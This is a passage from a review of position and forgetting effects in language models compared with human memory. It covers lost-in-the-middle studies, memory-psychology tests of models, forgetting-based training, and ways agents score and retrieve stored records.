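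The preference for successors also depends on a small part of each state-space model. Removing the 5% of internal channels that contributed most to it reduced the preference by 98% in Mamba and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, while removing random channels reduced it by 6% and 11%. In Recurrent-Gemma, the reductions were 68% for the chosen channels and 43% for random ones. Removing the top 1% had a larger effect than removing random channels in Mamba, but not in the other two models. The results from the two Mamba models suggest that state-space models can learn something like induction without attention heads. Recurrent-Gemma is weaker evidence because it combines its running state with attention to nearby tokens.

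*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer U-shape. The researchers gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", then asked it to complete one of them. It was most accurate for statements at the beginning and end. The dip in the middle was deeper when every statement used the same verb, which they attribute to faster forgetting after repeated input.

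Recency is easy to explain in such a model, because recent items have been through fewer rounds of forgetting. Airlangga and colleagues also added random tokens between the list and the question. This lowered accuracy at every position in the list, and most for recent items. Human recency likewise shrinks when a distracting task follows a list.

Primacy is harder to explain. The researchers looked for channels with long memories, which they defined as those where more than 70% of components kept at least 70% of their initial content to the end of the list. Keeping 70% over 500 tokens means losing less than 0.1% per token. These channels were concentrated in a few layers. When the researchers reset them as the first statement arrived, recall of that statement fell sharply, while resetting random channels had little effect.

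This shows that the model needs long-lasting channels to recall the first statement, but not why it recalls that statement better than one in the middle. Forgetting alone always favours the later statement. If a channel retains 99% of its content at each step, an item has 37% of its original strength after 100 steps and 61% after 50. So the first item must have some other advantage, such as entering an empty state where nothing interferes with it. This idea fits one of the researchers' experiments, in which filling the initial state of one layer with random values improved recall of the middle and flattened the U-shape. Resetting those long-lasting channels as a middle statement arrived would show whether they have a special role in primacy or store anything the model needs for a long time.

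These models have no attention weights, so primacy does not always require attention sinks or the accumulation of attention across layers. Either could still cause primacy in transformers, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve. Both kinds of model process text in one direction, which fits the contrast Salvatore and colleagues found between GPT-2 and T5, but both also learn by predicting the next token of similar text. Their resemblance could therefore come from a shared constraint, a shared adaptation or both. Repeating Chowdhury's measurement on an untrained Mamba would help separate these possibilities. If the untrained model's influence curve only rose towards the end, the trained model's primacy would have to come from training.

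## Tests that compare language models with people

Measurements inside a network give only indirect evidence of how well it will find a fact, so researchers also test models with tasks like those psychologists give people.

### The first tests, in 2023

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) named the "lost in the middle" effect in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*. They gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage in each set contained the answer. The others were the closest matches a search system could find that did not contain it.

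OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88% of the questions correctly when it received only the passage containing the answer, and 56% when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages, its accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the answer moved to the middle, at worst to below its accuracy with no passages.

In a simpler task, the models had to look up one random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly, but GPT-3.5-Turbo again did worst when the target was in the middle. Putting the question before the pairs as well as after them made lookup nearly perfect, presumably because causal masking otherwise prevents the model from using the question while it processes the pairs. Repeating the question barely changed the results with Wikipedia passages, so finding an exact match and using a relevant passage seem to be different problems.

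Liu and colleagues also tested encoder-decoder models, which share T5's general design. Position had little effect on these models' performance when inputs were no longer than their training inputs, but longer inputs produced the U-shape. T5's flat curve in Salvatore and colleagues' free recall experiment may therefore depend on the length of the list as well as on the missing causal mask.

Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, used a task closer to the lists psychologists use to test memory. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, read up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then some unrelated text, then a sentence about Paul to complete. An answer counted as correct if the right noun was more probable than any other noun. Recall was best for the first two or three facts and the last one or two, and lengthening the list hardly affected recall of those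 facts. In the Pythia models, primacy appeared at every size, but recency appeared only in some. An earlier set of Pythia models with a different training procedure showed recency more consistently, which suggests that recency depends more on training than primacy does.

Janik then compared two causes of forgetting. Repeating "Humpty Dumpty" between the facts and the question lowered recall slowly. Adding ten new facts, none of which contradicted the old ones, lowered it much more. The drop was larger when the new facts concerned the same people, and in that case the recency effect disappeared.

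Janik argued that models learn these patterns from text, which people structure to suit their own memories. This is unlikely to fully explain primacy, given the bias Chowdhury found in untrained networks. Janik also found that repeating the list helped more after a gap, and compared this to spaced study in people. But the delayed repetition came closer to the question, so recency could explain the extra benefit.

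### Position effects in newer models

Training can reduce the dip in the middle of the curve. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) gave Mistral-7B extra training on questions whose answers lay in short segments anywhere in inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model then lost much less information from the middle of its input. This supports the idea that retrieval demand shapes the curve, because changing where the useful information appeared in training changed the model's behaviour accordingly.

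The curve can have another shape on longer inputs. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with recent material. They often retrieved facts from the middle of long inputs better than facts from the start.

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They tested six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and measured each input as a share of the model's window. A short relevant passage appeared at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text, and the model had to judge whether a statement was true. The researchers defined the strength of the lost-in-the-middle effect as

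(first − middle) + (last − middle)

and set it to zero unless both differences were positive. If accuracy is 90% for the first position, 80% for the middle and 95% for the last, the effect is 10 + 15 = 25 points. If accuracy for the first position then drops to 78%, the effect is zero, although the end still has a 15-point advantage over the middle.

The U-shape, with higher accuracy at the start and end of the input than in the middle, was strongest when the input filled up to half the context window. Beyond that, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end remained higher. Earlier researchers who found a U-shape had mostly used short inputs, and some who found none had filled much more of the window.

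The models had only three context window sizes, so it is hard to be sure that the share of the window filled by the input matters more than other differences between the models. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the U-shape may be common on shorter inputs because models train mostly on short texts. If so, the poorer performance on material in the middle would partly reflect training, but nobody has compared otherwise identical models trained on texts of different lengths.

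The same experiment separated finding a fact from reasoning with it by pairing each reasoning question with one that asked only about a fact needed to answer it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82% of reasoning questions correctly when it got the paired question right and 38% when it got that question wrong. Position mattered much less when a model had found the fact, and hardly at all for some models.

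Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage test with newer models, using 500 questions in each of four languages. They measured the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of five positions for the answer. These are the results for four of the eight models, without extended reasoning:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
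|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still had a U-shaped curve, but it was much shallower than GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 2023. A gap of 2.1 points is only about ten questions, and the best and worst of five scores would differ by chance alone. Two DeepSeek models had flatter curves when they reasoned at length before answering.

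Some of the improvement since 2023 may come from an easier test. Liu and colleagues filled the input with passages that closely matched the question, whereas Li and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same dataset. A passage about the first Nobel Prize in physics stands out more among random articles than among other articles about Nobel laureates. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) used Liu and colleagues' passages and still found a position effect, but it tested one model on 40 questions, so each answer changed accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

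The surrounding text can greatly alter the effect of position. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long input. The rest of the input was similar problems, with or without solutions. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem was in the middle rather than at the end. It covers four models from the first half of 2026, with inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

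| Model | Middle, among solved problems | Middle, among unanswered problems | Copies in the middle and at the end, among unanswered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −56 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | −36 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −32 | −4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −20 | 0 |

Each condition had only 50 problems, so a difference of 4 points is two problems. The drops among unanswered problems are far too large to be due to chance, but they may not be failures of memory. A model that reads dozens of unanswered problems has to work out which one to solve, and the last one is a reasonable guess. In an earlier set of five models, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle were correct answers to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% of wrong answers to problems at the end.

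Neither of these studies covers models released in the second half of 2026. If the trend has continued, the best of those models probably have little trouble with simple lookup at any position. Developers' own reports may not provide the missing results. Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked the main results tables for the four models above and found coding and agent tests, but none of the seven established families of long-input tests they looked for.

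Newer tests of long inputs also require more than looking up one fact. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes three. In MRCR v2, a model has to reproduce one specific reply from a long conversation in which the user made the same request several times. In GraphWalks, it has to follow connections through a long list of links, and in Oolong, it has to combine information from many labelled items. A higher overall score on such a test may not show whether the model uses information in the middle of the input as well as information at the beginning and end.

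### Seven memory effects

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) used tests from the psychology of memory to look for seven effects known in people. They mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with two smaller open models for comparison. Lael Schooler had also worked on the original headline studies.

GPT-4.1 showed no serial position effect when it read lists of 12 related words and then judged whether each of 42 words had been on the list. The researchers contrast this with the U-shaped curve of people who studied similar lists, but those people had to recall the words, and the researchers acknowledge that people's curves are usually flatter in recognition. The model also recognized every studied word, so no curve could have appeared even if some positions were easier for it than others. Lists of 12 words are therefore too short to reveal a position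 effect, if there is one.

The model resembled people more closely when facts shared a person or place. In the human version, people learn facts such as "The lawyer is in the park" and later judge whether they have seen a given sentence. The more places they have learned for the lawyer, the slower and less accurate they are. Psychologists call this the fan effect, after the facts that fan out from one concept. According to rational analysis, it occurs because the word "lawyer" predicts a fact strongly if it appeared only in that fact, but predicts each fact only weakly if it appeared in 20.

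Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 lists of 980 facts pairing invented objects with invented locations. Each item appeared in 1 to 20 facts. The test mixed the studied pairs with new combinations of the same items.

| | Facts per item | Studied pairs judged old | New combinations judged old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 97% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 99% | 53% |
| People (Reder and Ross, 1983) | 1 | – | 9% |
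| People (Reder and Ross, 1983) | 4 | – | 22% |
| People (Wickelgren and Corbett, 1977) | 1 | 98% | 3% |
| People (Wickelgren and Corbett, 1977) | 2 | 90% | 7% |

False recognition increased in all three cases. Recognition of studied pairs fell in one human experiment but showed no consistent decline in the other or in the model. The model's false recognition figure for 20 facts per item is hard to interpret. The researchers used 20 objects and 20 locations at each level, which make only 400 possible pairs, and they report 400 studied pairs at the top level. That leaves no new combinations of those items, so it is unclear what the model falsely recognized. But the increase began at three facts per item, where this problem does not arise.

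The detailed results fit the rational theory less well than the general resemblance does. In ACT-R, the link from a cue to a fact weakens by the natural logarithm of the number of facts that share the cue. Going from 1 to 20 facts should therefore cut a studied pair's activation by ln 20, or about 3.0, if the cues' weights add up to one. The researchers measured GPT-4.1's evidence for a pair as the log odds of "old" against "new". The average rose from 6.6 to 8.3 for studied pairs and from −4.7 to about zero for new combinations. This looks more like a memory that adds up how familiar the parts of a pair are, which would increasingly accept new combinations without losing the studied ones.

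A growing context had a similar effect. False recognition rose from 13% to 65% during the test, while recognition of studied pairs stayed near its maximum. The model had become too likely to answer "old", although its accuracy alone might suggest forgetting.

GPT-4.1 also falsely recognized 11% of words that were closely related to a list but not on it, such as "sleep" after "bed", "rest" and "tired", compared with 5% of other words that had not been on the lists. The researchers treat this as a parallel with people, who are prone to the same mistake, but the two smaller models rejected every such word. Replacing words with nonsense strings lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 99.4% to 96.8%, and repeating one fact did not significantly harm recognition of the others. In these respects, its memory for the input looks like a more accurate version of people's memory, except that nonsense strings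 reduce its accuracy only slightly.

### Ten tasks, fifty people and nine models

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on the same material. Their practical interest was in simulated users. For example, a developer might train a tutoring program on simulated students. If those students never forgot anything, the program would learn the wrong way to teach real ones.

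Fifty people recruited online started a set of ten tasks, and forty finished all of them. In three tasks with short sequences, they repeated digits forwards, repeated digits backwards, and judged whether a letter matched the one shown one, two or three steps earlier. In two others, they recognized repeated words in a stream and kept track of who had moved to which city. They also memorized maps and crafting recipes, answered questions about a factual passage and about the order of events in a story, and retold another story.

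The nine models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, two Llama models and five versions of Qwen3. Each did the tasks in four ways. In the first, it received only the task. In the second, the researchers told it to simulate a human participant, and in the third they also reminded it that people have limited memory and make mistakes. In the fourth, they gave it a small memory store, described below.

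When given only the task, every model repeated 20 digits correctly, the highest score anyone received, while people averaged 6.88. The researchers describe the models as near-perfect on all ten tasks, but their full results include exceptions. Llama 3 8B repeated only 9 digits backwards. On the word stream, it got about 42 answers right before its third error, compared with 34 for people and 100 for the other models. Two Qwen3 models did worse than people at tracking moves between cities. Another scored zero on the letter task, probably because of how it formatted its answers, since even guessing would have scored higher.

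Telling models to act like people made little difference to most scores. Reminding them about limited memory had a larger but unpredictable effect. On forward digit span, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and both Llama models still repeated 20 digits, Qwen3-8B dropped to about 13, and one version of Qwen3-30B dropped to 4.3, well below people. The reminder brought many models closer to people mainly when they retold a story. GPT-5.4 also became more human-like after seeing five participants' complete responses to the same task, but responses from a different memory task hardly helped.

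In the fourth condition, a model could write notes in at most four labelled slots while reading the material. It then had to answer from the notes alone. The number comes from an estimate that people can keep about four chunks of information in mind. These are some of the average scores:

| Task | People | GPT-5.4, task only | GPT-5.4, reminder | GPT-5.4, four slots | Qwen3-8B, four slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
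| Digits forwards | 6.9 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 8 |
| Digits backwards | 5.9 | 20 | 19.9 | 12 | 9 |
| Word stream, correct answers | 34.5 | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 44.8 |
| Factual passage, out of 10 | 7.1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Order of events, out of 10 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 7.4 |

The slots brought many scores closer to those of people, but four slots alone don't limit memory tightly, because each can hold any amount of text. For exact sequences, the instructions therefore also limited each slot to one to three items, which allows at most 12 digits. GPT-5.4 repeated 19 and Claude Opus 4.6 still repeated 20, so both must have put more into their slots than the instructions allowed. The more human-like scores of other models may be due as much to following the instructions as to the size of the store.

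The instructions also build in a serial position effect by telling the model to form chunks "starting from the beginning" and to accept the loss of whatever comes after the slots are full. A model that follows them will remember the start of a long sequence and nothing of its end. This primacy without recency is unrelated to how people search their memories or how often they need the first item.

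Wang and colleagues also tried the method on a teaching problem. They wrote four versions of each of ten short biographies, making 40 documents in all, some easier to remember than others. One hundred people each read one document and answered questions from memory. The researchers checked how often a simulated reader agreed with people about which of two documents was easier to remember. Llama 3 8B with four slots agreed on about 65% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%, and other models gained less consistently. Each document had only 2.5 readers on average, so even a perfect simulation might not have agreed with the human results much more often.

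### When old values compete with new ones

Recency is most useful when information changes. Someone who asks for a patient's blood pressure usually wants the latest reading. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested whether models could retrieve either the first or the latest reading when given many.

Each model received a stream of assignments for 46 categories, such as "visual art: impressionism" and later "visual art: baroque". Each category took between 3 and 300 successive values. The researchers then asked for either the first or the latest value of each category. Failure to recall the first value would count as retroactive interference (from newer material), and failure to recall the latest would count as proactive interference (from older material).

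The table gives average accuracy across 39 models. For the latest value, the paper gives figures only for the smallest and largest numbers of values, but it reports that accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values. The figures marked "about" are estimates from such a line.

| Values per category | First value correct | Latest value correct |
|---|---|---|
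| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 50 | 96% | about 38% |
| 100 | 73% | about 25% |
| 200 | 46% | about 11% |
| 300 | 25% | 3% |

Every model did better overall on the first value than on the latest, but the size of the difference varied enormously. Chattaraj and Raj summarized each model's performance as the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188:

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
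| o1 | 186 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 186 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178 | 170 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 57 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126 | 1 |

Larger models did better on first values, with size accounting for 49% of the variation between models. For latest values, size accounted for only 6%, which was not significant. Reasoning models such as o1 were excellent at first values but no better than other models at latest values.

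Some individual scores look wrong. GPT-5 and o1 have the same score for first values, although GPT-5 fell to 38% correct at 300 values and o1 stayed at 100%. Even if GPT-5 had answered perfectly up to 200 values, joining the points with straight lines would give it a score of at most about 182. Llama 3.2 3B apparently got 0% with 3 values per category and 76% with 300, and five models from three developers have the same score of 162.5. The overall direction is probably reliable, since it holds for all 39 models, but exact comparisons between models are less reliable.

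Chattaraj and Raj call the result the reverse of the usual human pattern. In the experiments most like theirs, newer material disrupts older memories more than the other way round. But they did not test people, and they note that extensive earlier learning can make proactive interference stronger than retroactive interference in people too. A list with 299 older values per category certainly involves extensive earlier learning. Finding out whether people differ from models here would require testing people on the same stream, presumably with far fewer categories.

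Finding a category's first value may be easier than finding its latest. If all the initial values come first, as the description of the design suggests, a model can find them in the first 46 entries. If the order of updates is essentially random, finding every category's latest value means reading back through about 200 entries on average. The model also has to make sure that no later update exists, a check that initial values don't need because nothing can come before them. Ending the stream with one final update for each category would make the comparison fairer.

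With 3 values per category, wrong answers to the question about the latest value came mostly from near the start of the stream. With more values, their average position moved towards the middle, as it would if models were choosing among older values more or less at random. This suggests a less specific problem than a preference for old information. With 200 or more values, accuracy on latest values in any one session was either above 85% or below 5%. Chattaraj and Raj attribute this to competition within attention. A model might also settle on one way of answering for all 46 categories, in which case its errors would not be 46 separate failures of memory.

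This result counts against a simple version of the idea that recency is an adaptation in machines, in which models give more weight to more recent material. Barenholtz found that the usefulness of context in text declines as 1/distance. If the latest value of a category is 46 entries from the end, the one before it 92, and so on back through 300 values, a model that weighted them at that rate would give the latest 16% of the weight and the first 0.05%. The models instead recalled the first value about eight times as often as the latest.

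This result is weaker evidence against adaptation in general. Salvatore and colleagues attribute recency to what training requires, so the relevant environment is the training text, and ordinary text rarely changes one fact 300 times. Facts that take only 3 values must be far more common, and models found the latest of 3 values 94% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both questions, so a large disadvantage for new values is not inevitable. Models might have learned to favour recent text because doing so usually helps prediction, without learning to track which of many similar statements is current. Researchers could test this by training identical models on text in which facts change often or rarely, then comparing how well they find the latest value.

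### What a fair comparison requires

A person who repeats digits can no longer see them, but a model's context window still contains every one. In this respect, a model with a digit span of 20 resembles a person copying digits from a page. Researchers could make the task the same by letting people keep the page, or by taking the material away from the model too, as the four-slot experiment did. People with a contract open in front of them may well search its middle less carefully, which is a closer parallel to "lost in the middle" than forgetting is.

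Comparisons between models and people should use the same measure of memory as well as the same task. GPT-4.1 recognized fewer pairs as the list grew from 32 to 40, and Cao and colleagues count this as a similarity to people. But they compare it with a decline in human recall. They explain earlier in the paper that list length has little or no effect on human recognition once experimenters control for delay and attention, so by that standard the model's decline is a difference from people.

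Position effects are also hard to compare when overall accuracy differs. Suppose moving a fact from the middle to the end always multiplies the odds of finding it by 2.7. A person who finds it half the time in the middle will find it 73% of the time at the end, a gain of 23 points. A model that finds it 98% of the time in the middle will improve to 99.3%. The change in odds is the same, but on a graph the person's curve is steep and the model's is almost flat. If the model scored 100% in both positions, the test could not measure the effect.

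Researchers can make a model's task harder until its overall score matches that of people, but the way they do this can affect the comparison. Longer inputs can change the shape of the serial position curve, as Veseli and colleagues found, and more similar distractors can turn a test of memory into a test of interference. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that task difficulty and input length confound attempts to measure a model's own bias from its scores. A more convincing comparison would raise the difficulty in at least two ways and check that the curve keeps its shape.

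Similarity between models' scores and people's scores can be misleading, because it can rise even when a model fails the task. Wang and colleagues measured similarity by how far the models' scores would have to move to match the distribution of people's scores. With four slots, Llama 3 8B could not repeat any digit sequence reliably and scored 0, but its similarity to people rose from .32 to .68 because 0 is closer to the human score of 6.9 than its earlier score of 20 was.

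People and the models made different kinds of mistakes. When people repeated a sequence wrongly, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time. The figure was 87% for models reminded of human limits, which typically reproduced the whole sequence with one or two digits changed in the middle. Models with four slots tended to stop early instead. A wrong digit was followed by another wrong digit 71% of the time in people, 56% in the models with the reminder and 94% in those with four slots. A simulation could match people's average span exactly and still make mistakes that people rarely make.

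## Language models and agents given human-like forgetting

If forgetting is adaptive, building it into a machine should sometimes help. Researchers do this to make the machine perform better, to make it a better model of people, or to make it cheaper to run. A design can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. Wang and colleagues tried a four-slot memory because they had in mind simulated students, which should forget as people do even if that lowers their scores. That reason does not apply to an assistant that keeps a patient's medical history.

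### Forgetting while learning a language

Some cognitive scientists believe that limited memory helps children learn language by directing them to patterns among nearby words. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman found support for this in a small recurrent network, which learned a toy grammar better when he restricted its memory. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested the idea in transformers. They multiplied each attention weight by a retention value that depends on the distance *d* to the earlier token:

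retention = 1, if *d* < *E*

retention = 1 − ((*d* − *E* + 1) ÷ (*n* − *E*))^(1/(*eα*)), otherwise

*E* is the length of a buffer within which memory is perfect, *n* is the size of the context window, *α* sets the strength of the decay, and *e* is the constant 2.718. With *E* = 10, *α* = 2 and a window of 256 tokens, retention is perfect up to nine tokens back, then falls to .64 at ten, .44 at twenty and .17 at a hundred. Thamma and Heilbron call this decay a power law, but it reaches zero at the end of the window, whereas the recurrence curves for headlines and email have long tails.

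Each model had 13.7 million weights and was trained on BabyLM, a text collection that is roughly 56% transcribed speech. BabyLM has two versions, one with 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years, and one with 100 million. Each comparison used ten pairs of models. The two models in a pair started from the same random weights and received the same text in the same order, so they differed only in memory.

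Without the buffer, forgetting made the models slightly worse at predicting text. They also made many spelling errors, probably because the decay disrupted links between tokens within a word. With a buffer of ten tokens, forgetting had these effects:

| Change due to forgetting | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss (lower is better) | −0.0135 | −0.0207 |
| Grammar test, percentage points | +1.04 | +2.30 |
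| Fit to reading times, Natural Stories | −176 | −98 |
| Fit to reading times, Dundee | −17 | −18 |

The grammar test, BLiMP, checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The reading measures rely on people slowing down at unexpected words. Researchers calculate each word's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and measure how much surprisal improves a statistical prediction of reading times. The Natural Stories reading times come from people pressing a button to reveal each word, and the Dundee times come from eye tracking.

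The gain in prediction was small. A change of −0.0207 lowers perplexity by about 2%, and Thamma and Heilbron note that the gains are about as large as the differences between random starting points. But the gain was consistent across pairs, and grammar improved more substantially, mostly on rules that link fairly close words, such as subject-verb agreement.

Thamma and Heilbron's simplest explanation is that forgetting gives the model a head start, because most dependencies in language are local and a standard transformer has to learn this from data. If so, a memory limit helps because it matches the retrieval demand of the text, as the adaptive theory would predict. They expect the benefit to shrink with billions of words of training data, because a model can then learn the pattern without the limit. From 10 million to 100 million words, though, the benefit did not shrink and may have grown.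 The models trained for the same number of steps on both collections, so they went through the smaller one about ten times as often.

The result may also be confounded, because the retention values reduce attention weights without rescaling them to add up to one, so an attention unit that draws on distant tokens contributes less overall. Thamma and Heilbron argue that a later normalization step makes this harmless. In GPT-2, however, the residual copy is added to the attention output before that step, so forgetting also changes the balance between the two. Rescaling the weights would show how much of the benefit comes from forgetting itself.

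### A recency bias that improved the fit to reading times

Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, found that a different forgetting rule made models better at predicting how people read. They used ALiBi, the distance penalty on attention scores. A penalty of *m* per token multiplies the attention weight by e^(−*md*) before the weights are rescaled. Each of the four attention units in a layer had its own fixed penalty. The table compares these with Thamma and Heilbron's rule, using the settings from the earlier example:

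| Tokens back | Thamma and Heilbron | *m* = 1/4 | *m* = 1/16 | *m* = 1/64 | *m* = 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | .29 | .73 | .92 | .98 |
| 20 | .44 | .01 | .29 | .73 | .92 |
| 100 | .17 | .00 | .00 | .21 | .68 |

ALiBi gives each attention head a different rate of decay. In one head, an earlier token loses almost all its weight within a sentence, while in another it keeps two-thirds after a hundred tokens. Thamma and Heilbron apply the same moderate decay to every head.

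Clark and colleagues trained small two-layer models on 1,000 batches of the Pile, a large and varied collection of English text. Each batch had 2,097,152 tokens, so the total was about 2.1 billion. (The paper gives the size of one batch as the total.) They then tested surprisal on six collections of reading data and added up the improvements in fit:

| Model | Total fit to reading times |
|---|---|
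| No recency bias | 2,149 |
| ALiBi added only after training | 2,088 |
| ALiBi throughout, best single penalty | 2,288 |
| ALiBi throughout, four penalties | 2,553 |

The bias helped only when the model was trained with it, and a mixture of penalties helped far more than any single one. Clark and colleagues suggest that a mixture lets different units track different relationships. Units with steep penalties gave more attention to a verb's subject or object, which is usually close to the verb. For links between a pronoun and an earlier noun, the model relied relatively more on a unit with a gentler penalty.

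The models trained with ALiBi also lacked the standard model's rotary position encoding, so the comparison changed two things at once. Removing that encoding probably didn't cause the gain, because a model with no rotary encoding and only the weakest penalty, 1/256, scored 2,129, slightly below the standard model. A more serious limitation is that about 250 of the 404 points gained came from two measures of the same 14 people reading one Agatha Christie novel.

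### Why the two results may disagree

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. On Dundee, ALiBi barely changed the fit, and fleeting memory lowered it modestly. The clearest disagreement is on Natural Stories, where ALiBi raised the fit from 66 to 109 and fleeting memory lowered it. The sizes of these changes can't be compared, because the two groups used different statistical controls and different portions of the data.

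Thamma and Heilbron argue that ALiBi is a poor model of human memory because its biases are trainable, differ between units and extend over many tokens. Clark and colleagues fixed the biases in advance, so the objection about trainability doesn't apply to their experiment. The difference between units may be the main reason for the disagreement, since most of ALiBi's benefit depended on it. A person reading a story forgets the exact wording within seconds but remembers who the characters are, and a single decay rate can't represent both.

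The training text also differs. One study used at most 100 million words, mostly transcribed speech, and the other used 2.1 billion tokens of general text. ALiBi also made the model better at predicting text, which usually improves the fit to reading times in models of this size, so its success may come more from better prediction than from human-like memory. Fleeting memory improved prediction but worsened the fit, particularly for rare words, and none of the explanations Thamma and Heilbron tested fully accounted for this. The obvious next experiment would be to train one network on the same text with each rule, and with a mixture of fleeting-memory rates.

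They found that a human-like limit made the models better at learning language but worse at modelling human readers. It didn't reduce the computation they needed either, since they still calculated attention over the whole window.

### How agents score their records

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps or conversations. Its context window can't hold everything from past sessions, so developers store records outside the model and add a few to each new prompt. The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, chooses records by relevance. It converts the question and every record into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the records whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

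Designs that add human-like forgetting go back at least to 2023, when Memoria appeared. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, describe two other early systems: Generative Agents, which combined relevance with recency and importance, and MemoryBank, which used a scheme inspired by Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common form of the score:

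score = *a* × similarity + (1 − *a*) × e^(−*λ* × time since last access)

Each retrieval resets a record's time since last use to zero, so records in regular use continue to rank near the top. A system can also account for frequency separately. Rusu and colleagues, for example, also consider a record's number of past uses and its number of links to other records when they decide what to delete.

Other designs borrow from ACT-R. *Memory Bear AI* (2025) uses its base-level activation equation with a decay exponent of 0.3 to 0.7, and Sievers and Russwinkel, in *Personalized Interactions With a Social Robot*, connect an actual ACT-R model to a language model so that a robot can recall its past encounters with people. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) simplifies the equation to

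*B* = ln(uses + 1) − *d* × ln(time since last use + 1)

and adds relevance, along with optional terms for importance, reliability and other factors. The simplification drops the dates of all uses but the last. It therefore can't distinguish a fad from something of lasting use, the distinction that the tweets and Reddit comments showed to be important.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a dinner recipe, and the prompt has room for two of three stored memories. Here *d* is 0.5, and the total is *B* plus twice the similarity:

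| Memory | Uses | Days since last use | Similarity | *B* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a peanut allergy | 4 | 99 | .8 | −0.69 | 0.91 |
| Cooked pasta yesterday | 1 | 1 | .6 | 0.35 | 1.55 |
| Is having a laptop repaired | 3 | 0 | .1 | 1.39 | 1.59 |

The assistant retrieves the memories about the laptop and the pasta but not the allergy, so it may suggest a recipe with peanuts. Relevance alone would have put the allergy first. Setting *d* to zero for the allergy raises its total to 3.21 and puts it first again. The equation allows each memory its own decay rate, but something has to distinguish lasting facts like allergies from temporary ones like laptop repairs.

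### What evaluations of agents have found

The most direct test of decay as a way to rank memories produced evidence against it. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026) built a system that breaks conversations into short facts and gives each one a weight that falls exponentially with the number of conversational turns. Facts about who the user is never fade, ordinary facts drop out of the working store after 46 turns without a retrieval, and facts about passing states lose half their weight every turn. A retrieval restores the full weight and slows later decay, so an ordinary fact with ten retrievals lasts 206 turns.

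When Edogun and colleagues added this weight to the ranking, answer reachability (roughly, how often the system retrieves what it needs for the answer) fell by 5.3 percentage points. They therefore removed the weight from the ranking and used it only to move faded facts into an archive. The system searches the archive for every question, so it can still find faded facts.

With that arrangement, the system answered 63.4% of 1,985 questions correctly while retrieving 34% fewer tokens than ordinary retrieval from the transcript, which scored 61.4%. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The system's main advantage was on questions about dates, where it led by 25.5 points because it converted phrases such as "two weekends ago" into dates when it stored them. The reduction in tokens and the gains in accuracy came from storing compact facts, so they aren't evidence that decay helps.

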